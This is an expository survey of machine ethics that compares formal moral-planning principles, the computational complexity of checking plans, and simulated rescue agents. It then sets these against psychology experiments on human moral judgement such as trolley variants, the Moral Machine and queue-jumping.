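Suppose a robot has to deliver a crate, and a second crate blocks the way. The robot pushes the second crate onto a railway track, walks around it and makes the delivery. None of these moves does damage at the time, but a few minutes later a train hits the crate on the track. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, tested planning software on puzzles like this, in which trains arrive at fixed times.

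A program that follows the consequences far enough can trace this crash back to one push. But if the robot leaves two crates on the track and either alone would derail the train, neither push counts as a cause under the but-for test, as with the two polluting factories.

Judging steps separately can also be too strict. A robot that may never make things worse, even briefly, can't set a broken leg, because doing so hurts the patient. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel therefore judge a plan as a whole in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019).

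### Extending the principles to plans

In their model, a planning problem consists of the facts that hold at the start, a goal, the available actions, and events that happen at fixed times. Every action and every fact has a weight. A plan's total is the sum of the weights of all the facts that hold at the end. Lindner and colleagues define six principles, under which a plan is permissible if it meets these conditions:

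- **Deontology:** no action in the plan has a negative weight.
- **Utilitarianism:** the robot could not have reached any state with a higher total.
- **Do no harm:** no bad fact at the end would be absent if the robot had skipped some of the plan's actions.
- **Asimov's principle**, after the science-fiction writer's first law of robotics: no bad fact at the end is one that some other plan would have avoided.
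- **No instrumental harm:** no bad fact at the end is a means to the goal. It is a means if the plan would miss part of its goal once we delete that effect from some of the actions.
- **Double effect:** the plan satisfies deontology and the ban on instrumental harm, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, and its total is positive.

The do-no-harm principle gives the right answer about the two crates, because the train is safe if the robot skips both pushes. The principle must also cover skipping only some of the actions, because when a robot presses a light switch twice, the light ends up as it started if the robot skips both presses but not if it skips only one.

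The table shows the verdicts on two versions of the trolley problem, along with the difficulty of checking a plan:

| Principle | Pull the switch | Push the onlooker | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permissible | Impermissible | Linear time |
| Utilitarianism | Permissible | Permissible | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Impermissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's principle | Impermissible | Impermissible | PSPACE-complete |
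| No instrumental harm | Permissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Permissible | Impermissible | co-NP-complete |

Doing nothing always satisfies the do-no-harm principle, since there are no actions to skip. Asimov's principle forbids even doing nothing, because the robot could have saved the five, so the robot has no permissible plan in either case.

The ban on instrumental harm still faces the problem of closeness. It forbids the push only because a single fact, "the onlooker is dead on the track", represents both his location and his death.

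One new difficulty is that the principles apply only to the final state, so the do-no-harm principle permits a robot to break someone's arm as long as it mends the arm before the plan ends. Lindner and colleagues suggest adding a fact such as "this person has been hurt", which stays true forever. Grandi, Lorini and Parker, in *Moral Planning Agents with LTL Values* (2023), instead express values in a logic of time. In their example, a robot shares toys between two children. The rule against taking other people's toys applies at every moment, while the rule that both children should have equally many applies only at the end.

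The last condition of double effect uses a plan's total, which includes every fact at the end, even those the robot had no influence on. Pulling the switch scores 4, as it did in HERA, so it passes. But if ten people have already died elsewhere and the modeller records this with a weight of −10, the total falls to −6 and pulling the switch becomes impermissible. HERA's version for single actions avoids this problem by counting only what the action causes.

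The do-no-harm principle can also forbid a plan for failing to perform an accidental rescue. In one of Benninger's examples, a crate is already on the track when the robot starts. The robot plans to take two steps to the right and push a different crate upwards onto its target. If it skipped one step, it would be standing below the crate on the track, and the same push would clear the track before the train came. The crash is therefore "avoidable by skipping an action", and the plan is impermissible. The principle does permit the robot to stand still, although the train would crash in that case too.

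Benninger's software failed to detect this at first because it stored each move with exact positions. "Push the crate at this square" is impossible from anywhere else, so the shortened plan did nothing useful. He treated this as a defect and rewrote the actions as plain directions, which changed the moral verdict. One could equally say the first version was right, since the crash would have happened without the robot.

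### How hard it is to check a plan

A program checks the deontological rule by reading through the plan once and looking up the weight of each action. The check is linear, so doubling the length of the plan doubles the time it takes.

The principles about causing or using harm take more computation to check, because the program may have to try every way of leaving actions out of the plan. A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ versions. Checking these principles is co-NP-complete, which roughly means that one counterexample can quickly show that a plan is impermissible, but confirming that none exists can require a huge search. Computer scientists generally believe that no method can avoid such a search in every case.

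Utilitarianism and Asimov's principle are probably harder still to check, because the program has to compare the plan with everything else the robot could have done, and those alternatives may be far longer than the plan. Both checks are PSPACE-complete, meaning they are among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, with no limit on time.

Lindner and colleagues prove this for utilitarianism by hiding another problem inside the moral one. Take any planning puzzle, and add two actions:

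1. The robot can perform the first at any time, and it adds 1 to the total.
2. The robot can perform the second only after solving the puzzle, and it adds another 1.

Everything else has a weight of 0. The plan "perform the first action" has a total of 1, which is the best possible if and only if the puzzle has no solution. A program that could always check utilitarian permissibility quickly could therefore quickly determine whether any given planning puzzle has a solution.

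These results describe the worst cases and how fast they grow, but they don't predict how long a particular check will take. A ten-step plan has only 1,024 versions. In Benninger's third puzzle, the shortest plan has five steps and kills a cat, while the shortest harmless plan his software found has 22 steps and therefore 4,194,304 versions. His fastest methods still found the harmless plan in under a second. They could reject a harmful plan as soon as they found a shortened version that was better, and they didn't need to check a plan further if it ended with no bad facts.

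The fourth puzzle was the same except for an added train crash that nobody could prevent. The fastest methods now needed 12 to 14 minutes, and others had found nothing after an hour. Every plan ended with a bad fact, so before accepting one, the software had to confirm that no shortened version would have prevented the crash. A robot would face this problem constantly in a world that already contains plenty of harm.

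The amount of computation also depends on what the program has to determine. Grandi and colleagues rank values by importance and compare plans by the most important value on which they differ. Comparing two plans takes polynomial time, which is usually manageable, but establishing that no plan is better than a given one is PSPACE-complete. So a robot can often show that its plan is the best of ten candidates even when it can't show that no better plan exists.

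The deontological check takes little computation because somebody has already decided which actions are bad, so its speed is not an argument for deontology as a moral theory. A robot that follows rules can still face an equally hard problem before it has a plan to check, because finding a plan that reaches a goal is itself PSPACE-complete in general.

### Five rescue robots

Many robots can't finish planning before they act, because they learn about new opportunities on the way. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026), in *Moral Rebel Agents*, study when a robot should depart from its instructions in such cases. They simulate a rescue vehicle that has orders to save one particular person and may come across others. They compare five agents:

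- **Amoral** goes straight to the assigned person.
- **Utilitarian** also picks up other people when this raises its utility.
- **Deontic** goes to the assigned person but refuses to enter hazard zones.
- **Utilitarian-Deontic** picks up other people and avoids hazard zones.
- **Dutiful** does the same, but makes a detour only if it can still save the assigned person.

The utility of a state is

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time.

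An agent that uses this formula compares its current state with the state it would be in after picking up another person. Suppose the vehicle is on its way to John, whom it has orders to save, when it comes within five steps of Sheila. Picking her up adds 50 and the trip subtracts 5, so the Utilitarian agent goes to get her. If John then dies because of the delay, the agent loses 100, but its forecast omits this loss because it ends when Sheila is on board.

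Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran every agent on the same 1,000 random maps. Each map was a grid of 20 by 20 squares with five people, five hazard zones of 4 by 4 squares, and a safe haven in one corner. The vehicle could carry two people at once and had 45 units of time to reach each person. In one condition, entering a hazard square took six units instead of one. In the other it took no extra time, although it still counted as breaking the rule. The agents saved the assigned person in these shares of the runs:

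| Agent | Hazards cost time | Hazards cost no time |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 72.6% | 100% |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 63.3% |
| Deontic | 81.3% | 81.1% |
| Utilitarian-Deontic | Relatively low | 50.7% |
| Dutiful | 81.2% | 81.1% |

When hazards cause delays, the Deontic agent does better than the Amoral one, even though the Amoral agent considers only the assigned person. The Amoral agent takes the shortest route without allowing for the delays, and avoiding hazards happens to correct this flaw in route planning.

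Without the delays, the same rule leads to fewer rescues. The Amoral agent saves the assigned person every time, while the Deontic agent fails in almost 19% of runs. The hazard zones cover up to a fifth of the map, so many of those failures probably involve people stranded in a zone the agent refuses to enter. Whether the refusal is right depends on why the zone is off limits (the vehicle could spread a fire, for example), but the simulation doesn't include a reason.

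The Dutiful agent also saves more people in total than the Utilitarian-Deontic agent, averaging 1.54 against 1.36 when hazards cause no delay, even though it is allowed only one extra rescue per mission. An agent that maximised rescues over the whole mission would, by definition, save at least as many people as the Dutiful agent, so this result does not show that keeping commitments beats maximising utility. The Utilitarian agents do badly because they judge one detour at a time, while the Dutiful agent's extra check makes it look further ahead.

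### Looking back from every possible outcome

In the rescue vehicle example, the outcome of each move is certain. When outcomes are uncertain, the usual approach is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) applies an alternative by the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. In hypothetical retrospection, you imagine looking back on your decision from each of its possible outcomes and ask whether it was a mistake, given what you knew when you made it.

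Hansson's example is a choice between an apple and a coin toss that wins a holiday in Hawaii on heads and nothing on tails. You should toss the coin, because taking the apple means passing up an excellent chance of something much better. If you toss and lose, you have no reason to reproach yourself, since the chance was well worth taking.

To automate this, Kolker and colleagues let the possible outcomes of different actions count against one another. Outcome x of action A counts against outcome y of action B if, according to some moral theory,

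1. x is better than y, and
2. A was a better choice than B before anyone knew the outcome.

The program selects the action with the highest probability of an outcome that nothing counts against.

They apply this to a library system that could recommend a book to a student with an exam the next day. The system infers that the book is useful from the fact that all the other students borrowed it. If the system recommends the book, the student has a 0.6 chance of using it. The chance of passing is 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it. Recommending it therefore gives a 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 chance of passing, compared with 0.3 for making no recommendation. If passing is all that matters, the system recommends the book.

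If the system also has a rule against using other students' data, every outcome of recommending the book is open to objection because it breaks that rule. Staying silent is open to objection only if the student fails, which has a probability of 0.7. The system therefore stays silent, because this gives a 0.3 chance of an outcome that isn't open to objection, compared with zero for recommending the book.

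When there is only one theory and one scale of utility, the procedure always selects the action with the highest expected utility, as the usual approach would. Nothing can count against that action, because no other action was a better choice beforehand. Something always counts against an action with lower expected utility, because it must have some outcome that is worse than some outcome of the best action.

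The results differ when utilities fall into classes, where anything in a higher class is immeasurably better than anything in a lower one. This lets a modeller rank holidays above apples without saying how many apples a holiday is worth. But then even a tiny chance of a holiday outweighs a lifetime supply of apples. Kolker and colleagues recognise this problem and conclude that expected utility must play some part.

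### Should Hal steal the insulin?

The main advantage of hypothetical retrospection is that it can combine moral theories that share no common scale. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Pereira and colleagues (2025) extend it to multi-step plans and apply it to a dilemma from the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Hal, who is diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and will probably die without it. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have her permission to enter her house and take it.

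In the simple version, Hal's next delivery is two hours away. If he waits, he has a 0.6 chance of dying each hour. If he steals the insulin, there is a 0.6 chance that both live, 0.15 that only Hal dies, 0.15 that only Carla dies and 0.1 that both die. One theory is utilitarian and gives each death a weight of −10, and the other forbids plans with any chance of theft.

Stealing at once has an expected utility of 0.15 × (−10) + 0.15 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−20) = −5. If Hal waits for both hours, he survives with a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, so the expected utility is 0.84 × (−10) = −8.4.

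If neither theory takes priority, the program chooses the plan with the lowest "non-acceptability". For each theory, it adds up the probabilities of the outcomes to which that theory objects:

| Plan | Expected utility | Utilitarian objections | Objections to theft | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal at once | −5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait an hour, then steal | −8 | 0.76 | 0.4 | 1.16 |
| Wait for both hours | −8.4 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |

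By the program's rules, Hal should therefore stay at home, where he will probably die, because the program weighs objections by how likely they are and ignores how serious they are. An offence that is certain to happen, whether theft or illegal parking, outweighs an 84% chance of a death.

For their experiments, Kolker and colleagues use a longer version with the delivery 200 minutes away, divided into ten-minute steps. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each step without insulin, and Carla has a 0.1 chance once hers is gone. Hal may get caught on the way to her house, and he can leave money for what he takes. One theory now cares only about Hal's welfare and another only about Carla's. The program selects these plans:

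| Theories | Plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equally ranked | Steal | 0.109 |
| Hal's welfare first | Steal | 0 |
| Carla's welfare first | Wait | 0 |
| Both, with a ban on theft | Steal | 0.237 |
| Both, with a ban on theft without compensation | Steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

The 0.109 in the first row comes from outcomes in which Hal takes the insulin and Carla dies. Hal has a 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128 chance of staying alive and free for long enough to take it, and Carla then has about an 85% chance of dying in the remaining 18 steps, which gives 0.109 when multiplied. Kolker and colleagues suggest that the figure comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin but dies anyway, but their own definitions rule this out. No other plan gives Hal a better chance, so the theory about his welfare produces no objection to this one, however it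 turns out. Because the objections concern Carla's welfare, the figure drops to 0 when Hal's comes first, although he is no more likely to survive.

The same arithmetic shows why the ban on theft determines the result in the simple version but not in the long one. In the simple version, a plan to steal always leads to a theft, so the ban adds 1 to the plan's score. In the long version, Hal usually dies or gets caught before he can steal anything, so the ban adds only 0.128. Waiting would score almost 1, because he has almost no chance of surviving for 200 minutes. The program permits the theft partly because Hal is so unlikely to succeed. If he were certain to succeed, the ban alone would add 1, and the program would require him to wait.

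### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Ranking the theories is one way to handle uncertainty between them. If the people responsible for a system trust one theory more than another, the higher-ranked theory can block objections based on the lower one. This method is crude because, if Hal's welfare ranks first, the slightest improvement in his chances justifies any risk to Carla.

A ranking also can't represent 70% confidence in one theory and 30% in another. Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman's method can, because it gives each theory a credence and chooses actions by a vote among the theories, with a limited budget of votes. But Kolker and colleagues point out that the method has difficulty comparing a theory that scores actions with one that only permits or forbids them. Hypothetical retrospection avoids that comparison by counting objections, so a trivial objection counts as much as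 a grave one.

The 2025 planner can also combine moral theories with ordinary goals. A company's investment software might find that donating to charity is always the most ethical next step, and keep donating until the company is bankrupt. The planner therefore rejects any plan whose expected cost of reaching the goal exceeds a set budget.

The planner solved each version of Hal's problem in under a tenth of a second, but the problem has only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect its running time and memory use to grow exponentially, and they recommend the method for small problems that need careful ethical scrutiny.

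### Absolute prohibitions and small risks

The theory that forbids any chance of theft applies an absolute rule to risk. This may be workable for theft, since people can usually avoid stealing, but it is not workable to ban any chance of killing an innocent person. Almost every drug kills somebody eventually, so a doctor could prescribe hardly anything. Giving such a death infinite negative weight leads to the same result, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of it makes the expected loss infinite.

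The obvious repair is to forbid an action only if the probability that it breaks the rule is above a limit, say 5%. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argue that this fails too. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can save them only by shooting the skier. The rule allows you to shoot a skier who is trying to kill the ten, but never an innocent one. You think there is a 4% chance that this skier is innocent, which is below the limit, so you may shoot.

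Now suppose a second skier on another slope is threatening ten other people, and again there is an independent 4% chance that the skier is innocent. You may shoot this one too. But if you shoot both, the probability of killing at least one innocent person is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.0784,

or almost 8%. The rule permits each shot and forbids the plan that consists of both.

An absolutist could apply the limit only to complete plans, but then has to say where a plan ends. Suppose the limit is a 1% chance of causing a death, and a drug has a one-in-10,000 chance of killing each patient. A plan to treat 100 patients is just below the limit, and adding one more patient puts it just above. If the limit covers a doctor's whole career, the 101st patient has to go without a drug that was safe enough for the first 100.

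Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch reply that the duty not to kill is owed to each person separately. On this view, you may shoot both skiers, because the risk to each is considered separately and no one person bears the combined risk of 8%. This reply fits the idea behind many deontological theories that we shouldn't lump people's claims together, and it also solves the doctor's problem. A program could implement it by recording the risk to each individual, so that two 4% risks to the same person would still add up.

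This reply has difficulty with large numbers. If a 4% risk of death is acceptable for each person, a plan that exposes a million people to that risk is within the limit, although it will probably kill about 40,000 of them. The theory would need another way to forbid the plan, and any rule that counts expected deaths would bring back the adding up that the reply was meant to avoid.

Another approach, part of what Seth Lazar calls deontological decision theory, gives the duty a large but finite weight and multiplies it by the probability of a violation. Suppose killing an innocent person counts as 100 times worse than failing to save someone. Shooting one skier then has an expected moral weight of 0.04 × 100 = 4, which is less than the ten lives it saves. Shooting both has an expected weight of 8 and saves 20 lives, so the verdicts on the single shots and on the plan agree.

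Kolker and colleagues, following Hansson, warn that if the acceptable risk depends on the benefits, the theory may turn into an elaborate form of utilitarianism. This is slightly overstated, because the weight can apply only to killings by the agent, which a utilitarian would not accept. But the prohibition on killing is no longer absolute, since you would be allowed to shoot a skier you knew to be innocent if more than 100 lives were at stake.

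## How the verdicts compare with human moral judgement

The arguments about Hal's insulin, the two skiers and the children in Horton's case all rely on what seems right to most people. Psychologists can test whether people do judge this way, at least in simplified cases, and their experiments show how well a formal model predicts people's judgements. Whether a machine ought to agree with people is a separate question. In a society that approves of slavery, a machine that followed a perfectly accurate model of people's moral judgements would be wrong about slavery.

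### Which dilemmas people find hard

In the trolley problem, HERA's utilitarian principle requires the bystander to pull the switch, but its Pareto principle does not. Both principles require the boat's crew to throw the heaviest man overboard. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) predicted that people would find a dilemma harder when the principles disagree.

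They recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and showed them three dilemmas in pairs. The third was about a pregnant woman. If her doctors treat her, her triplets live and she dies. If they don't, she lives and the triplets die. This has the same structure as the trolley problem. For each pair, participants chose the harder decision:

| Pair | Chose the first | Chose the second |
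|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy or trolley | 30 | 30 |
| Pregnancy or boat | 38 | 22 |
| Trolley or boat | 44 | 16 |

The pattern fits the prediction, but the evidence is weak. Kuhnert and colleagues report the 38–22 split as significant at the 5% level, but an exact two-sided binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.052, just above the cut-off. The boat was also the only dilemma of its type in the experiment, so people may have found it easier for reasons other than its structure. Kuhnert and colleagues call for a replication with more participants.

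The people in the study also did not say which options were permissible. Sheskin and Baumard (2016) examined permissibility more directly in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*. They found that people think it is acceptable in some circumstances to maximise welfare, but not required, and that they reject trades in which the gain only equals the loss.

None of HERA's principles matches both findings. The utilitarian principle forbids leaving the switch alone. It would also permit killing one person to save another, because those two options have equal totals. The Pareto principle permits leaving the switch alone, but it also permits killing one person to save another. The principle of double effect forbids that killing, since −1 + 1 is not greater than zero, but Lindner and colleagues don't apply it to refraining from action.

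### Inferring what someone intended

A HERA modeller must list the agent's intentions, whereas people usually have to infer them from what the agent did. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) modelled this inference in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*.

The model assumes that agents choose the plan with the highest expected utility. An outcome is intended if the agent would have chosen a different plan had that outcome not been part of the decision. Suppose a bystander diverts a trolley from five people to one. The bystander would still pull the switch if doing so killed no one, so the death is a side effect. Saving the five is intended, because the bystander would have no reason to pull the switch if they weren't there to save.

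In a variant, the side track loops back towards the five people, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the loop. According to the model, the bystander intends the collision but not the man's death. Earlier research had found that people judge diverting the trolley less permissible here than in the ordinary case, although the same numbers of people die and are saved. The modeller can partly avoid the problem of closeness by giving the collision its own negative weight, because HERA's double-effect principle then forbids the action whether or not the death is a means.

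An observer doesn't know what the agent wants, so the model uses Bayes' rule to infer it. Somebody who diverts a trolley from one stranger towards two probably wanted to kill. If the one person was the agent's brother, the agent may have wanted to save him instead.

The model then combines a score for intention with a score for lives:

permissibility = 0.8 × intention score + 0.2 × lives score

The intention score is 1/(1 + e^(−7(x − 0.7))), where x is the probability that the agent did not intend harm. The lives score is 1/(1 + e^(−0.3d)), where d is the number of lives saved minus the number lost. An action's overall score is 0.8 times the intention score plus 0.2 times the lives score. If the bystander saved five people but killed one, and we assume a 10% chance that the bystander intended harm, the action scores 0.8 × 0.802 + 0.2 × 0.769 = 0.80. If someone saved one person but killed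 two, and we assume a 60% chance that they intended harm, the action scores 0.8 × 0.109 + 0.2 × 0.426 = 0.17. Both probabilities are made up for illustration.

In the experiment, 100 people judged 11 versions of the trolley problem, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on the tracks. They found diverting the trolley more permissible when it saved more people and killed fewer. They found killing a brother less permissible than killing a stranger, and saving a brother less permissible as more strangers died for it. The model's output had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers when it had five adjustable parameters, and 0.95 when it had three.

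The fit is very close, but it is to averages over 11 similar scenarios, and Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues report no test on new ones. They do describe a promising scenario for such a test, in which the agent first diverts the trolley towards five people and then throws a second switch that sends it down an empty track. The model evaluates the whole plan and classifies the intention as harmless. The researchers expected people to agree but did not collect judgements to check.

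### Killing ten to help a hundred

Berreby and colleagues' weighting formula multiplies the badness of a death by the number of deaths, but people seem much less sensitive to the number of deaths than this implies.

Engelmann and Waldmann, in *Moral Reasoning with Multiple Effects*, told participants about a prime minister who redirects a river to help one tribe, knowing that ten members of another tribe will die of thirst. She helps 1, 5, 20 or 100 people, depending on the version. In some versions these people would otherwise die, and in others they are already fine and become healthier. Other versions involved animals or plants. Each of 432 participants read one version and rated how justified the action was on a scale from 1 to 10.

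Whether lives were saved or improved had a large effect on the ratings (effect size 0.25), while the number helped had a small effect (0.06). Participants thought it less justified to save one than to save 20 or 100, but their ratings for saving five and saving 100 did not differ significantly. With every weight set to 1, the 2017 formula would give 5 − 10 = −5 for saving five and 100 − 10 = 90 for saving 100.

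To see whether values could explain the ratings, Engelmann and Waldmann asked 250 other participants how much they valued people, fish and roses when healthy, threatened, improved or dead, on a scale where a healthy chimpanzee counted as 1,000. They then calculated how much value each action gained and lost compared with doing nothing. These gains and losses explained 43% of the variation in average ratings across the 24 versions. The values didn't rise detectably with group size either, but each participant saw only one group size, which makes such an effect harder to find.

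The participants also judged justification and responsibility separately, whereas a permissibility rule treats them as one. Helping more people made the prime minister's action seem more justified, but it didn't make her seem any less responsible for the ten deaths.

In a later thesis, *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, Engelmann (2022) describes a model that predicts permissibility from the observers' own utilities and accounted well for judgements in two experiments. Engelmann also reports that people can be more lenient when an action leads to harm through a chain of events than when it causes harm directly. The link seems weaker to them, so they think the agent was less able to foresee the harm. The formal systems give a death the same weight regardless of the length of the chain that leads to it.

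### Trading civilians for soldiers

Trolley problems offer only two options, so they can't show whether people would prefer something in between. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, asked 1,745 people how a country should end a war it is certain to win. It can fight on, which kills soldiers, or bomb enemy civilians, which brings surrender sooner and kills fewer people in total. Participants judged 21 versions with different numbers of lives at stake, in one round where nobody had wanted the war and another where either the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians supported it.

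In at least one round, 71% of participants chose to sacrifice some of the civilians but not all of them. A plain weighted sum can't produce such choices except as a tie. The average answers fit a different function of the millions of civilians spared (c) and soldiers saved (s), which is approximately

v = √α × √c + √(1 − α) × √s

Here α is the weight of civilians, which was 0.61 when nobody had wanted the war. Suppose six million soldiers are at risk and every civilian killed saves two of them:

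| Civilians spared (millions) | Soldiers saved (millions) | 0.61c + 0.39s | Square-root function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.83 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 1 | 4 | 2.17 | 2.03 |
| 0 | 6 | 2.34 | 1.53 |

The weighted sum is highest when the country kills every civilian at risk. With any other weights, it is highest when the country kills all of them or none of them, or it is the same however many die. The square-root function is highest when the country spares one million civilians, because each additional life in a group adds less than the one before.

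A programmer could put square roots into the 2017 formula, but how the model divides the world into events would then matter even more. Thirty deaths with a weight of 1 each would count as 30 if they were separate events, but as √30, about 5.5, if they were a single event.

Consent also changed the weights. α rose to 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered and fell to 0.49 when the civilians supported the war. At 0.80, the best option in the table is to spare two million civilians. This supports Tucker's proposal to set the weights according to context before adding anything up.

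Guzmán and colleagues also checked whether each person's answers were consistent. If one answer implies that A feels more right than B, a later answer should not imply that B feels at least as right as A. Someone answering at random would typically produce 61 such contradictions. Between 71% and 78% of participants, depending on the round, produced none. Even among people who chose compromises when nobody had wanted the war, 59% had no contradictions.

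The researchers take this as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which an emotional alarm that forbids harm competes with reasoning about how many lives are saved. Greene replied that his theory doesn't rule out compromises. Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer in *Reply to Greene* that his theory can't explain why the compromises are so consistent. Predicting verdicts doesn't require settling this dispute, because many people answer as if they were maximising something, whatever the mechanism is.

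However, consistency does not prove good judgement, because a participant who killed every available civilian in all 21 versions would have passed the test perfectly.

### When people allow queue-jumping

Default rules with exceptions suit everyday norms better than trolley problems do. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) asked participants when it is acceptable to jump a queue. They used 25 scenarios set in a deli, at an airport and outside a bathroom, and analysed answers from 301 of the 407 people they recruited. In the deli, one customer has dropped a spoon and needs another, one is diabetic and urgently needs sugar, and one just wants a sandwich.

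A rule that lets people jump the queue if they don't want its main service (buying food, at a deli) explained only some of the answers. The share of participants who said yes varied widely, both for people who wanted the main service and for people who didn't. Awad and colleagues describe permissibility as "graded" and conclude that people don't use a simple rule. But each participant answered only yes or no, so if 60% allow something, that may be because different participants follow different simple rules.

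Participants also estimated how each case would affect the people in the queue, and what would happen if everyone in that situation jumped the queue. The last estimate correlated most strongly with their verdicts. *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* reports finer tests of the same idea, using a story about fishermen. The researchers varied how many people would be interested in doing the same thing and how many it would take to cause harm, and the answers followed their model's main predictions. Olson's test of universal law asks what would happen if everyone with a certain purpose acted on it, but people's judgements apparently also depend on how many people have that purpose.

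To predict the verdicts, Awad and colleagues designed a network with three layers: the facts of the scenario, estimates of how it affects people, and a final yes or no. In a short paper with the same title, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2025) compare two versions of it with standard machine-learning methods:

| Method | Verdicts predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Three-layer network, better version | 78.7% |
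| XGBoost | 78.7% |
| Random forest | 76.5% |
| Support vector machine | 71.2% |

According to the abstract, the model outperforms standard methods, but its accuracy only equals that of XGBoost, a common method based on decision trees. Its advantages are faster training and steps that a person can follow from the situation to the verdict.

### What the Moral Machine can tell a programmer

The Moral Machine survey covers far more people than any of these experiments. Visitors to its website chose between two possible outcomes of an unavoidable car crash. By 2018 it had collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Overall, respondents preferred to spare people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and Taiwan, and stronger in a group that included much of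 Latin America.

Turning these answers directly into weights would be a mistake. The respondents had found the website and chosen to take part, so they didn't represent their countries. They also had to favour somebody, so a person who thinks age shouldn't matter could say so only by choosing on some other basis and hoping that any apparent effect of age would cancel out. And they knew exactly who would die, whereas a car would have to act on estimates.

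Moral judgements may differ between countries because of decision biases rather than different values. These biases are leanings towards one response that don't come from the value of the outcomes. According to *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations (2022)*, cultures differ in their decision biases but value outcomes similarly. The paper's model predicts both which option people choose and how long they take. If the paper is right, a program that inferred weights from choices alone could mistake a bias for a value. The paper doesn't settle why the Moral Machine's results differ between countries, since the Moral Machine's dilemmas involve features such as age that other experiments may leave out.

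Even with perfect data, the designer would have to choose whether a car changes its weights when it crosses a border or applies one country's preferences to people in the other.

### Different norms for robots

Apart from the Moral Machine, all these experiments are about what humans may do. People don't always apply the same norms to machines.

Malle and Scheutz, in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, studied a dilemma in which four people will die unless the agent sacrifices one. People blamed a human agent more for acting than for doing nothing, and the reverse held for a robot. A robot that followed people's judgements about human agents could therefore be blamed for doing nothing.

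People don't necessarily want robots to be utilitarian. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, in which the agent has to choose whom to rescue and doing nothing isn't an option. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. A web survey of about 19,000 people found the same pattern. To reproduce it with group weights, a programmer would have to give each culpable person less than half the weight of an innocent one.

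Many people would rather machines didn't make moral decisions at all. In the nine studies of *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray asked about driving, law, medicine and the military. They trace part of the aversion to a belief that machines lack a complete mind, an objection that better weights wouldn't address.

There may sometimes be good reasons to hold robots to different norms. For example, a rescue robot with nothing comparable to a pair of arms to lose could not appeal to Muñoz's prerogative. But this difference doesn't explain Malle and Scheutz's results, unless a human who kills one person to save four suffers some harm that a robot doesn't.

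### Relationships, roles and refusals

The formal models use weighted events to represent how many people are affected, and causal rules to distinguish harm used as a means from harm that is a side effect. Both factors clearly influence people's moral judgements, though the experiments suggest that numbers have a weaker effect than simply multiplying by the number of people would imply. People also care about things that the models leave out or include only if someone thinks to add them.

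In the model of Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, an agent who puts loved ones first values a brother as much as 30 strangers. The 2017 framework could represent this with a group weight, but the weight would have to depend on the agent, since the man on the track may be one bystander's brother and a stranger to others.

None of these experiments varied role or character systematically, so their effects are harder to assess. The inference model could account for character by starting with a higher probability that a known murderer wants to kill, but the researchers used the same starting probabilities for every agent. A natural guess is that people would judge a doctor and a passer-by differently for the same omission.

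People also reinterpret situations. Awad and colleagues note that someone might think the deli queue is for buying food, or for getting anything from the cashier. A customer who skips the queue to ask for a spoon looks like an exception under the first reading and a queue-jumper under the second. In a formal system, the modeller chooses the reading before the program starts.

A weighted sum also fails to capture some concerns about fairness. Neuroscience News reports an experiment with icy water in which university students chose to inflict more pain in total rather than let one person suffer far more than the others. The "least bad" principle of Berreby and colleagues would give the same verdict if the model treated each person's pain as a separate event, whereas a sum over events would favour the option with less total pain.

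Finally, people sometimes refuse to trade one value for another. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions published in November 2025, discusses research on "taboo trade-offs", which people resist making explicitly. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making*, also from 2025, argues that people generally avoid active trade-offs once they recognise a decision as moral, and that real life rarely offers death tolls as clear as those in the war experiment. Participants in that experiment had to pick an option, so it shows that people can make consistent trades when forced to, but not that they would choose to make them. HERA's designers suggest that a robot could hesitate when its principles conflict. Hesitating is closer to refusing a trade-off than following an absolute ban is, because a ban still produces a verdict.

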